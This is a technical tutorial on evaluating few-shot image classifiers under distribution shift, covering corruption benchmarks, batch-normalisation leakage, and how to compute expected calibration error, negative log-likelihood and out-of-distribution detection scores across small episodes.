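# Evaluating few-shot classifiers under distribution shift: calibration, negative log-likelihood and out-of-distribution detection

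## Few-shot classifiers and why accuracy does not show whether to trust them

Few-shot classification means sorting inputs, usually images, into classes for which a model has only a handful of labelled examples. An ordinary image classifier learns each class from hundreds or thousands of images, and if it is retrained on just five images of something new, it will more or less memorise them. Few-shot systems avoid this by doing most of their learning beforehand on other classes, so they need only a small adjustment to learn new ones.

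Researchers have mostly judged few-shot classifiers by accuracy, the share of answers that are right. But the classifiers also attach a probability to every answer, and anyone who acts on an answer has to decide how far to trust that probability. Snell and Zemel (2020), in *Bayesian Few-Shot Classification with One-vs-Each Pólya-Gamma Augmented Gaussian Processes*, cite medical diagnosis as a use where a classifier needs to indicate clearly when an answer is uncertain. This need is greatest under distribution shift, when the inputs differ from those the model learned from.

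### Episodes and meta-training

The basic unit of few-shot classification is the episode, a small classification task. It has a support set, the few labelled examples from which the model learns the classes, and a query set, the examples the model must classify. An N-way K-shot episode has N classes and K labelled examples of each, so a 5-way 1-shot episode has five labelled examples. Random guessing gets 1/N of the queries right on average, which is 20% with five classes and 5% with twenty.

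Meta-training comes before any test and produces a meta-learner, a model trained on many small tasks so that it can learn a new task from a few examples. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) bases its meta-training on the principle that "test and train conditions must match". The procedure picks a few classes, such as cats and dogs, at random from a large set and draws a support set and a separate batch of queries from them. It then measures the model's error on the queries and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This repeats with other classes, typically for tens of thousands of episodes. Each task serves as a training example, as a single image does in ordinary training.

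The classes in a test episode never appear in meta-training, but this alone doesn't count as distribution shift here, because the support set provides labelled examples of them. Shift occurs when the queries differ from what the support set and earlier training have prepared the model for.

### From a support set to probabilities

The methods below differ in how they use the support set, but they finish in the same way. For each query the model computes one number per class, the logit, which is higher the better the query fits the class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

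p(class k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Since the N probabilities add up to 1, confidence can't fall below 1/N. A 5-way classifier's confidence is therefore at least 20%, whatever the picture shows.

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) introduced the prototypical network in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, its features. The mean of the support images' features for a class is that class's prototype, and the logit of a query for the class is minus the squared distance between the query's features and the prototype. In the 1-shot case, each prototype is the features of the single example. The weights stay fixed at test time, so a new support set changes only the prototypes.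 Meta-training adjusts the feature network to raise the probability of the true class. Snell and colleagues found that it helps to train on episodes with more classes than the test has. For 5-way tests, they trained on episodes of 60 classes with one dataset and of 20 or 30 with another.

Gradient-based learners do change their weights for each task. The best known is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. The network is an ordinary softmax classifier, and meta-training searches for starting weights from which one or a few steps of gradient descent on the support set give a good classifier. With starting weights θ, step size α and support-set error L, one step gives θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ). Meta-training then changes θ to reduce the error of θ′ on the queries, which requires differentiating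 through the adaptation step. This takes a lot of computation, but a shortcut that drops the second derivatives did about as well in the paper's own comparison (63.15% accuracy against 63.11% for full MAML on one 5-way 5-shot test). Reptile, from Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, is simpler. It samples a task, trains on it for several steps, and moves the starting weights a fraction of the way towards the trained ones. Its meta-training doesn't need to divide a task into support and query sets. At test time, both methods take a few gradient steps on the support set and then classify the queries with the softmax.

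The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In a prototypical network with two classes, squared distances of 1 and 3 give a confidence of 0.88, and so do squared distances of 101 and 103, although the second query resembles neither class. Willette, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Learning Low Rank Covariance Factors for Energy-Based Deterministic Uncertainty*, identify this as one source of overconfidence far from the support data. With squared distances, confidence can even rise as a query moves away from both prototypes. If the two prototypes are at 0 and 1 on a line, a query at 2 gets a confidence of 0.95, and a query at 10 gets one that rounds to 1.

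### Two datasets and their clean scores

Most of the experiments use two image collections. Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Researchers usually shrink the drawings to 28 × 28 pixels, rotate them by multiples of 90 degrees to create extra classes, and reserve 1,200 characters for meta-training. MiniImageNet, which Vinyals and colleagues took from ImageNet, has 60,000 colour photographs of 84 × 84 pixels in 100 classes. Snell and colleagues used 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing, and later papers often use the same split.

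Few-shot classifiers score so high on Omniglot that accuracy barely distinguishes them. The prototypical network scored 99.7% and MAML 99.9% in 5-way 5-shot episodes, and they scored 96.0% and 95.8% in the harder 20-way 1-shot episodes. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) introduced a replacement dataset partly because recent methods had become almost perfect on Omniglot. MiniImageNet leaves more room for improvement. The prototypical network scored 49.4% and MAML 48.7% with one example per class, and 68.2% and 63.1% with five.

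The near-perfect scores are also partly due to an easy set-up. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) uses the task originally released with the dataset, a 20-way 1-shot choice among characters from one alphabet, with fewer training classes. On this task, a prototypical network had an error rate of 13.7%, compared with 4.0% on the popular version, which mixes alphabets. With only five alphabets for training, its error rate rose to about 30%. Even without image corruption, then, we can learn rather little from accuracy on clean images about how a model will perform when conditions change.

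### Three kinds of shift

Corruption looks like the mildest change. Each query still belongs to one of the N classes in the support set, but noise, blur, weather or digital effects have degraded the image, which makes the right class harder to identify. Willette and colleagues corrupt only the queries and keep the support set clean, roughly as if someone had registered good reference pictures and then had to work with a dirty camera.

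In a change of domain, the model meta-trains on one kind of image and is tested on another. Vinyals and colleagues took a model trained on Omniglot characters and tested it on 10-way 1-shot episodes of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its accuracy was 72%, compared with 93.8% on Omniglot episodes with twice as many classes. The support and query images both come from the new domain, so the queries aren't unusual relative to the support set, but the features the model learned to rely on no longer suit the images.

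The third shift is a query whose class is missing from the support set. *One Representation to Rule Them All* (Kvinge, Howland and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an episode with Newfoundlands and pugs in the support set and a Labrador among the queries. The Labrador photograph may be sharp and come from the same collection as the rest, but none of the available labels is correct, and the classifier will pick one anyway. In the usual out-of-distribution (OOD) test, the unfamiliar input might be pure noise or a digit among photographs of animals. Differences between dog breeds are subtler, and which breeds count as unseen depends on which ones the episode happens to include, so the next support set may contain Labradors and leave out pugs.

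Accuracy usually drops under such shifts, but confidence may not drop with it. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of predictions that are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the standard comparison with a weather forecaster, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that calibration gets worse under shift even where accuracy partly holds up, a result that *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) takes as its background. But confidence can stay calibrated when the inputs shift. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) derived a necessary and sufficient condition for this in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, and some shifts satisfy it. Calibration under shift therefore has to be measured, and researchers still do this much as Ovadia and colleagues did. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026), for example,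 plots calibration error on corrupted photographs as the shift grows stronger.

### A decision that accuracy cannot settle

Suppose a classifier gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 4 for a wrong one, and scores 0 for deferring, which means handing the query to a person. An answer that is right with probability p scores p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 points on average. This is positive only when p is above 0.8, so the sensible policy is to answer in that case and defer otherwise.

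This is a case of Chow's rule (1970). Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state it with losses instead of gains. If the loss is 1 for an error, 0 for a right answer and c for a deferral, the classifier should answer only when the probability of the best class exceeds 1 − c. Their example of c = 0.2 gives the same threshold of 0.8. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* starts from a threshold t and derives the penalty an exam needs to make t the break-even point. The penalty is t/(1 − t) points per mistake, or 4 points when t is 0.8. The paper also criticises graders that count only right answers, because they give nothing for deferring and so make guessing always the better choice.

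In practice, p is unknown, so the user has to apply the policy to the model's confidence instead. Suppose model A reports 0.9 on every query but is right only 60% of the time. Under the policy, it answers every query. If its confidence were accurate, each answer would gain half a point on average, but each one actually loses a point on average (0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1). Over a thousand queries, the user expects to gain 500 points and loses 1,000. Model B is also right 60% of the time but reports 0.6 on every query, so it always defers and finishes on zero. The two models have the same accuracy, even though model A is dangerous to use.

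Willette and colleagues measured two few-shot classifiers on a test that pools clean and corrupted Omniglot characters. The classifiers had nearly equal accuracies of 60.9% and 60.8%, but their confidence differed from their accuracy by 34.1 and 5.9 percentage points respectively.

That mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. It is 0.30 for model A and zero for model B, but B achieves zero simply by reporting the same confidence every time. Suppose a model C reports 0.95 on half the queries and 0.25 on the other half, and is right exactly that often in each half. Its accuracy is also 60% and its ECE is also zero, yet it can answer the first half at a profit and leave the rest to a person. ECE does not measure whether confidence separates answers that are likely to be right from those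 that are not.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) asks how good the probabilities are as a whole. It averages minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class, so lower is better. If all three models work on 5-way episodes and spread their leftover probability evenly over the other four classes, they compare like this:

| Model | Reported confidence | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Points per query |
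|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 0.9 | 60% | 0.30 | 1.54 | −1.00 |
| B | always 0.6 | 60% | 0 | 1.23 | 0 |
| C | 0.95 or 0.25 | 60% | 0 | 0.93 | +0.38 |

NLL ranks the three classifiers in order of usefulness, but a lower NLL can come from higher accuracy or better calibration, and the score alone doesn't show which. NLL also requires the true class to be one of the N classes, so it can't be computed for the Labrador.

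Any answer to that query loses 4 points, so the only good option is to detect it and defer. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) measures how well a score allows this. Familiar and unfamiliar queries are mixed together and ranked by how unusual they look according to the score, and AUPR is higher when the unfamiliar ones come first. Because AUPR depends only on the order, a model that reported 0.99 for every familiar query and 0.98 for every unfamiliar one would get a perfect AUPR with confidence as the score, but the policy of answering above 0.8 would still answer every unfamiliar query. The two Omniglot classifiers with such different calibration errors had AUPRs of 0.867 and 0.869.

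## Building the test: episodes, corruptions and out-of-distribution queries

Every score in the last section depends on which queries went into the test and how the network processed them. A classifier can look well calibrated because the corruptions were mild, or robust because it could draw on a whole batch of queries to correct for the shift. Building a test takes six steps, and it's best to finish them before computing any score:

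1. Split the classes into training, validation and test classes that don't overlap.
2. Draw the test episodes from the test classes and save them, so that every method gets the same support sets and queries.
3. Decide whether the shift affects the queries, the support set or both.
4. Choose the corruptions and their severities, and keep a clean version of every episode.
5. Choose the queries from unseen classes.
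6. Set aside validation data for the choices that remain, such as when to stop training.

The class split needs some care even when the training and test classes don't overlap. CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, has 100 classes in 20 groups, one of which is trees. If a model trains on maples and is tested on oaks, the test class is new but similar to one it has already seen. *Bridging Few-Shot Learning and Adaptation* (Bennequin, Bouvier and colleagues, 2021) therefore splits CIFAR-100 by group, with 13 groups for training, 2 for validation and 5 for testing.

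### The ImageNet-C corruptions

Most corruption tests borrow from ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). The benchmark applies 15 corruption algorithms to ImageNet's validation images and includes four extra corruptions, one per family, for validation.

| Family | Main corruptions | Extra corruption |
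|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Most of the corruptions imitate a physical cause. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and spatter represents rain or mud on a lens. Each corruption has five severities, which Hendrycks and Dietterich describe as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing", so the main set has 75 versions of every image. Where possible, the algorithm also varies the corruption at a fixed severity, so that no two images get the same fog.

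They set these severities for ImageNet photographs, but few-shot images are usually much smaller. A blur six pixels wide covers less than 3% of the width of a 224-pixel image but more than a fifth of a 28-pixel Omniglot character. Shrinking a large image after corrupting it doesn't solve the problem, because shrinking averages neighbouring pixels and so removes some of the noise. For this reason, *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) doesn't shrink ImageNet-C images and uses the 64-pixel version, one of several small versions that Hendrycks and Dietterich provide. Bennequin and colleagues instead kept the original settings by using MiniImageNet photographs at 224 pixels rather than the usual 84. They dropped the five slowest corruptions to save computing time.

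A corruption also has to be realistic for the images. *GenFormer* (2024) applies the corruptions to medical images but leaves out snow, frost and fog. Weather effects are also unrealistic for handwritten characters, so corrupted Omniglot is better understood as a test of how a classifier responds to image damage in general than as a way to predict its performance in a particular use.

### Which images to corrupt

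Suppose a prototypical network has two prototypes, at 0 and 1 on a line, and a query from the first class lies at 0.2. The network picks the right class with a confidence of 0.65. Now suppose fog adds 3 to the features of every foggy image. If the support images and the query are all foggy, the distances between them don't change, so the prediction and its confidence stay the same. If only the query is foggy, it moves to 3.2, and the network picks the wrong class with a confidence above 0.99. Real corruptions don't move all features by the same amount, but the example shows why fog can do much more harm when it affects only the query.

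Willette and colleagues imitate the dirty camera from the last section with two designs, Omniglot-C and MiniImageNet-C. Both keep the support set clean and apply 17 corruptions to the queries at severities 0 to 5, where 0 is the original image. They use 1,000 random episodes for Omniglot and 600 episodes for MiniImageNet. Bennequin and colleagues point out that one could collect a new support set when conditions get worse, but a person would have to notice the problem and label new images each time. The range of severities is the main strength of these designs, because researchers can check whether confidence falls as the images get worse.

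Snell and Zemel apply the same corruption to the support set and the queries. They use Gaussian noise, impulse noise and defocus blur, all at severity 5, on 1,000 episodes for each of three test settings with natural images. Their example is a hospital whose images differ from the training data. Its doctors would label a few of their own images, so the support set would share the peculiarities of the queries. Errors can still arise because the network learned its features on clean images and the prototypes are themselves noisy. With only one severity, the design can't show how calibration changes as the shift grows. Tests on new domains, such as those in *Prompt Tuning Vision Language Models with Margin Regularizer for Few-Shot Learning* (2025), have the same structure but no artificial corruption.

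Bennequin and colleagues built FewShiftBed, a public testbed for support-query shift, in which the support set and the queries have different shifts. An episode might have shot noise on the support images and altered contrast on the queries. Neither the test classes nor the test corruptions occur in training. This imitates a system that is set up under imperfect conditions and then used under different ones. Support-query shift is much harder than a single shared shift. Their own method scored 59.9% on 5-shot MiniImageNet episodes with support-query shift and 75.2% without it.

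Splitting both the classes and the corruptions discards many images, since an image of a test class under a training corruption belongs to no split. CIFAR-100 has 60,000 images, so 19 corruptions at five severities could give 5.7 million corrupted images, but the FewShiftBed version has only about 2.6 million. The testbed also includes one natural shift, a dataset of handwritten characters in which each writer is a domain. Many writers supplied fewer than two examples of most letters, so these episodes can have only one support image and one query per class.

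In FewShiftBed, all the queries in an episode share one shift. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Adversarial Alignment for Realistic Support-Query Shift Few-shot Learning*, drop this condition and apply randomly chosen corruptions to each image, with up to four different ones per episode, as if the images came from several devices in different weather. A method therefore can't rely on estimating one common shift for all the queries.

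These artificial shifts are stand-ins for natural ones, and success on them may not carry over. *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) reports a comparison between standard training of a few-shot classifier and training on artificial domains made from its source data. On photographs of birds, satellite images and pictures of skin lesions, training on the artificial domains changed accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.02 percentage points, and every 95% interval included zero. This result concerns training rather than testing, but it is a reason to include at least one natural shift in the test.

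### Queries from unseen classes

Unseen-class queries should come from test classes that are missing from the episode's support set. Training classes are a poor choice because the network has already learned features that suit them. Images from another dataset are also a poor choice because a detector could separate them by resolution or background without recognising an unfamiliar class. The unseen-class queries should also be as clean as the familiar ones, since otherwise a high score may only mean that the detector is detecting blur.

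The proportion of out-of-distribution queries also has to stay fixed, because changing it would change the AUPR of even a random ranking. Snell and Zemel draw equal numbers of queries from classes inside and outside the support set.

### How batch normalisation leaks information

Many of the networks in these experiments contain batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each feature using its mean μ and variance σ² over a batch of images:

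a′ = γ(a − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here γ and β are learned numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An ordinary classifier uses statistics from the current batch during training and stored averages at test time, so its prediction for one test image doesn't depend on the others. Stored averages work badly for some meta-learners because each task has its own statistics. Bronskill, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *TaskNorm*, found that MAML with stored averages did no better than chance. The original MAML instead computes μ and σ² at test time from the images passing through the network, usually all the episode's queries together, so each prediction depends on the other queries. Methods that use the queries jointly are called transductive.

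This can undo the shift that the test is supposed to measure. Say a feature has mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and fog adds 3 to it. If every query in the batch is foggy, the layer subtracts a mean of 3, which removes the fog's effect on the feature. If half the queries are clean and half are foggy, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.8, so a typical clean query ends up at −0.83 and a typical foggy one at +0.83. This brings the foggy queries closer to 0 but moves the clean ones away from it. Willette and colleagues ran into this problem when large batches of clean and corrupted queries made performance on clean images worse. They also considered the set-up unrealistic.

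Transductive batch normalisation has a large effect on scores. When Bennequin and colleagues added it to a prototypical network, accuracy on 5-shot MiniImageNet episodes with support-query shift rose from 47.6% to 53.7%. Nichol and colleagues saw an improvement in every case they tried, including on clean images.

Nichol and colleagues also supplied the remedy, which is to compute the statistics separately for each query, from the whole support set plus that query. This stops information from passing between queries. In the fog example, with 25 clean support images, a typical foggy query ends up at about 2.5, so the network still has to deal with the fog. With only five support images it ends up at about 1.7, because the query makes up a sixth of its own batch. In 1-shot episodes, therefore, a query still noticeably reduces its own shift.

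Willette and colleagues use this scheme for MAML and Reptile, while their prototypical networks use averages stored during training. Neither method leaks information between queries, but part of any difference they report between MAML and a prototypical network may come from the normalisation.

Transductive methods are legitimate if the real system also receives its queries in batches, as when someone sorts an archive of photographs. Bronskill and colleagues warn that these methods may fail when queries arrive one at a time, or when the mix of classes differs from the one in training. Transductive methods also use more information than other methods, so a comparison that doesn't label them is unfair. Some use more than batch normalisation. For example, the method of Jiang and colleagues also runs self-supervised learning on unlabelled test data. One can check for an undeclared leak by classifying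 the same queries together and then singly. If the probabilities differ, information is passing between queries.

### Choosing validation data

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, since fitting a model to them would make it look more robust than it is. They allow standard augmentation such as cropping, as well as other distortions such as uniform noise. Their reason is that robustness to one kind of corruption often doesn't transfer to others. They cite earlier work in which a network fine-tuned on one type of blur still couldn't handle other blurs.

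A researcher can break this rule without training on any corrupted images, by using scores on the test corruptions to pick the learning rate or the stopping point. Corrections to confidence are especially sensitive to this kind of tuning. A correction fitted on severely blurred test images will produce a low calibration error on those images, but a real user wouldn't have known that blur was coming. The tuning shows up as a good score on the test corruptions and a clearly worse one on new corruptions of similar difficulty.

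Validation data can be clean images from the validation classes, to represent a user who expects no shift. It can also be images from those classes under separate corruptions, to represent a user who expects some damage but doesn't know which kind. Either choice is fair as long as every method in the comparison uses the same one. FewShiftBed uses the second, with validation classes and corruptions that both differ from those in the test. Its experiments train for 40,000 episodes and keep the version of the model with the best validation accuracy.

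Jiang and colleagues publish their full split of corruptions. Training uses seven, including Gaussian noise and defocus blur. Validation uses shot noise, motion blur, fog and pixelation, and testing uses impulse noise, zoom blur, brightness and JPEG compression. Every family of corruption, such as noise or blur, appears in all three lists, so a model tested on impulse noise has already been trained on another kind of noise. Holding out a whole family would be a stricter test.

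The four extra corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich can be used for validation or for testing, but not for both at once. *BIRD* (2025) describes experiments that use them for testing, where models are made robust to the main corruptions and then evaluated on the extra ones. If the 17 corruptions of Willette and colleagues all come from the 19 in the table above, at least two of the extra ones are already part of the test.

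### Averages that include clean images

A "corrupted" score is often an average over severities, and it matters where the average starts. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up errors over severities 1 to 5 and report the clean error separately. The averages that Willette and colleagues give for Omniglot-C and MiniImageNet-C also include severity 0. If all six levels have equal weight, the average over the truly corrupted ones is

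corrupted score = (6 × average − clean score) / 5

On 5-way 5-shot Omniglot-C, the prototypical network has an average accuracy of 60.9%. This average includes clean queries, on which its accuracy is 99.7%, so its accuracy on corrupted queries is only about 53.2%. Excluding clean queries also raises the average calibration errors from the last section, from 34.1 and 5.9 percentage points to 40.9 and 6.8.

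Including severity 0, the clean data, in the average can also hide a difference between methods. In 20-way 1-shot episodes, MAML and ProtoSNGP, a variant of the prototypical network, appear tied, with average accuracies of 44.35% and 44.37%. ProtoSNGP is more accurate on clean data (97.4% against 92.0%), but MAML leads by 34.8% to 33.8% when severity 0 is excluded.

Even a score that leaves out severity 0 partly reflects the classifier's accuracy on clean images. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich compared ResNet-50 with the older AlexNet. Averaged over corruptions, ResNet-50's error was 77% of AlexNet's, but its increase in error from clean to corrupted images was 105% of AlexNet's. ResNet-50 did better on corrupted images because it did better on all images, so a corrupted score should be reported with the clean one.

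### Corruption that destroys the label

At high severities, an image may no longer contain enough information to identify its class, in which case no method can beat guessing. In a 5-way episode, the best possible NLL is then ln 5, or about 1.61, which a classifier reaches by giving each class a probability of 0.2. Results from such images are recognisable because all the methods have nearly the same accuracy, close to 1/N, and the least confident one has the best calibration error.

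That classifier may simply be underconfident on all inputs. Willette and colleagues noticed this with Reptile, which had the lowest calibration error on unseen-class queries in one Omniglot setting but was also underconfident on clean images. Averaging over severities makes the problem harder to spot. On 5-way 1-shot MiniImageNet-C, the prototypical network's average accuracy over severities 1 to 5 is about 30%, ten points above chance, so it may well do no better than chance on some of the harsher corruptions.

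Low accuracy alone doesn't prove that a corrupted image no longer shows enough to identify its class, because the classifier may be missing something that is still visible. To check, people can label a sample of the corrupted images at each severity, at the resolution the classifier receives. If they succeed where the classifiers fail, the images belong in the accuracy comparison. If they fail too, the images can still be used to test calibration, since the right confidence for them is close to 1/N.

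## Computing expected calibration error over many small episodes

For each query in the saved episodes, we record the classifier's confidence and whether its prediction was correct. Let Z be the confidence, and let Y be 1 if the prediction was correct and 0 otherwise. Then E[Y | Z] is the share of correct predictions among those with confidence Z. A perfectly calibrated classifier has E[Y | Z] = Z, and the true calibration error is the average absolute difference between the two, E|E[Y | Z] − Z|. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives the same definition for two-class problems.

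Nobody can compute this quantity directly, because a confidence such as 0.7134 may occur only once in the whole test, and one prediction doesn't have a meaningful accuracy. ECE gets round the problem by grouping predictions into bins. In the usual version, as set out by Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2021), in *Meta-Calibration*, M bins of equal width cover the range from 0 to 1:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

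Here n is the number of predictions, nₘ is the number in bin m, acc(m) is the share of them that are right, and conf(m) is their average confidence. Take 100 predictions that fall into three bins:

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 30 | 75% | 0.20 | 0.080 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.45 | 30 | 12 | 40% | 0.05 | 0.015 |

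The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.125, which many papers write as 12.5%. This equals the difference between the average confidence (72.5%) and the accuracy (60%) only because the classifier is overconfident in all three bins. Gaps in opposite directions would partly cancel in the overall averages but not in the ECE, so the ECE is never smaller than this difference.

### Reliability diagrams and the largest gap

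A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. The points for a perfectly calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal, while points below it indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence. The three bins above give points at (0.95, 0.75), (0.70, 0.60) and (0.45, 0.40), all below the diagonal and further from it as confidence rises. In a 5-way test, the diagram is empty to the left of 0.2, the minimum possible confidence.

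ECE doesn't show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident, so the direction is worth checking. *Shallow Bayesian Meta Learning for Real-World Few-Shot Recognition* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports an ECE of 55.68% on 5-shot miniImageNet episodes for SimpleShot, a method that assigns each query to the nearest class mean. SimpleShot's accuracy was 80.33%, so it can't have been overconfident by more than 20 points on average, and most of the error must be underconfidence. If all of it is, the average confidence was about 25%, barely above the 20% minimum for five classes.

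The diagram also doesn't show how many predictions each bin contains, so it's best to draw a histogram of the confidences underneath. These counts matter most for the maximum calibration error (MCE), which is the largest gap in any bin, or 0.20 in the example. *Revisiting Logistic-softmax Likelihood in Bayesian Meta-learning for Few-shot Classification* (Ke, Cao and colleagues, 2023) lists both ECE and MCE for 14 methods. On 5-way 5-shot episodes of bird photographs, one of the paper's own models and a Bayesian version of MAML both have an ECE of 0.018, but their MCEs are 0.223 and 0.047 respectively. The bin with the gap of 0.223 can hold at most 8% of the predictions, because a larger share would push the ECE above 0.018.

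Whether such a bin is a problem depends on its confidence level. Ke and colleagues found that the models they trained with this model's objective tended to be underconfident at low confidence, which would lead a user to defer too often rather than trust wrong answers. A large MCE can also arise by chance. If a bin contains a single prediction with confidence 0.55, its gap is 0.45 when the prediction is right and 0.55 when it is wrong, however good the classifier is. MCE is therefore only informative when every bin has plenty of predictions.

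### How binning hides and creates error

Binning causes two opposite errors. The first is that wide bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose a bin runs from 0.6 to 0.8 and holds 50 predictions with confidence 0.62, of which 80% are right, and 50 with confidence 0.78, of which 60% are right. Both groups are off by 0.18, but the bin has an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 70%, so its gap is zero. Narrower bins would separate the groups.

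Narrow bins contain fewer predictions, so chance alone can create gaps between accuracy and confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier's accuracy in a small bin rarely matches its average confidence exactly. Since ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, chance gaps in either direction add to the total. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) notes that any deviation from the diagonal therefore biases the estimate upwards for perfectly calibrated models. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) proves that, for imperfect models too, the ECE measured on test data is on average at least as large as the true calibration error of the binned classifier, which reports each bin's average confidence.

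For n predictions with confidence p, the gap between accuracy and confidence expected from chance alone is roughly 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Quadrupling the number of predictions in a bin halves this gap. The effect is mostly negligible for an ordinary image classifier tested on 10,000 images, but an episode often has only 75 queries.

### One ECE per episode, or one for all of them

Few-shot researchers can either pool the predictions from all episodes and compute one ECE, or compute an ECE for each episode and average the results. They usually report accuracy as an average over episodes, which equals the pooled accuracy when the episodes are the same size, but averaging ECE gives a very different result from pooling.

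Consider a 5-way episode with 15 queries per class, and sort its 75 predictions by confidence into 15 bins of five. Suppose the classifier is perfectly calibrated and its confidence is close to 0.6 throughout. The number of right predictions in a bin can only be a whole number from 0 to 5:

| Right out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.010 | 0.077 | 0.230 | 0.346 | 0.259 | 0.078 |
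| Gap from 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Multiplying each gap by its probability and adding the results gives an expected gap of 0.166. Every bin has the same expected gap, so the expected ECE of the episode is also about 0.17, although the true calibration error is zero. Testing on more episodes doesn't remove this bias. The average over 600 episodes will be very close to 0.17, with a narrow confidence interval that excludes zero.

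Pooling 600 such episodes gives 45,000 predictions, or 3,000 in each of 15 bins, and the false gap almost disappears. The table compares the two approaches for perfectly calibrated classifiers with confidence near 0.6 and near 0.95. It also includes one very large episode. MiniImageNet has 600 images per class, so a 5-way 5-shot episode can have up to 2,975 queries.

| How the ECE is computed | Predictions per bin | Expected ECE at 0.6 | Expected ECE at 0.95 |
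|---|---|---|---|
| Per episode, 75 queries | 5 | 0.166 | 0.077 |
| Per episode, 2,975 queries | about 200 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Pooled over 600 episodes of 75 | 3,000 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

These figures treat the predictions as independent, but queries in the same episode share a support set. One misleading support image can spoil many predictions at once, so the true effect of chance on a pooled ECE is somewhat larger.

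*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) finds that, for a version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, the estimate's bias becomes negligible when the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of predictions. Pooling episodes meets this condition because each new episode adds predictions to the same bins. Computing a separate ECE for each episode keeps the sample at 75 predictions, however many episodes there are.

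The last column of the table shows why the bias is especially harmful in a test of distribution shift. If a classifier stays perfectly calibrated while its confidence falls from 0.95 on clean queries to 0.6 on corrupted ones, its average per-episode ECE still rises from 0.08 to 0.17, so it wrongly appears to lose calibration under corruption.

The bias can also hide real calibration errors. If a second classifier reports 0.6 but is right 70% of the time, its true error is 0.10 and its expected gap in a bin of five is 0.179. The first classifier has a true error of 0 but an expected gap of 0.166, so the two could easily seem equally well calibrated.

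### What pooling hides

Pooling has a weakness too, because overconfident and underconfident episodes can cancel out. Suppose a classifier always reports a confidence of 0.7, but is right 90% of the time in half of the episodes (say, cars against flowers) and 50% of the time in the other half (breeds of dog). Over the pooled predictions, its accuracy is 70% and its ECE is zero. Yet its confidence is off by 0.20 in every episode, and someone who uses it only for dogs will trust it too much.

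The right figure depends on how the classifier is used. Pooled ECE suits someone who receives queries from a random mixture of tasks. A hospital or factory that sets up the classifier once, with one support set, needs to know how far off the confidence is within a single task.

The same cancellation happens between levels of corruption. If a classifier reports 0.8 confidence on every query and is right on 95% of clean queries and 65% of badly corrupted ones, pooling equal numbers of both gives an ECE of zero. Predictions should therefore be pooled across episodes but kept separate by severity, and preferably by type of corruption as well.

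One can compute average confidence minus accuracy for each episode and keep the sign. Chance errors in opposite directions then average out, so this signed gap has no upward bias. If the gaps spread more widely across episodes than chance would produce, the episodes differ in calibration. With 75 queries at a confidence of 0.6, chance alone gives the signed gap a standard deviation of about 0.06. In the example with cars and dogs, the signed gaps would cluster around −0.20 and +0.20, which is far too wide a spread to be chance.

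Larger episodes help too, where the data allow them. Omniglot has 20 drawings per character, so a 5-shot episode can have at most 15 queries per class, but miniImageNet has enough images for many more.

### What published figures mean

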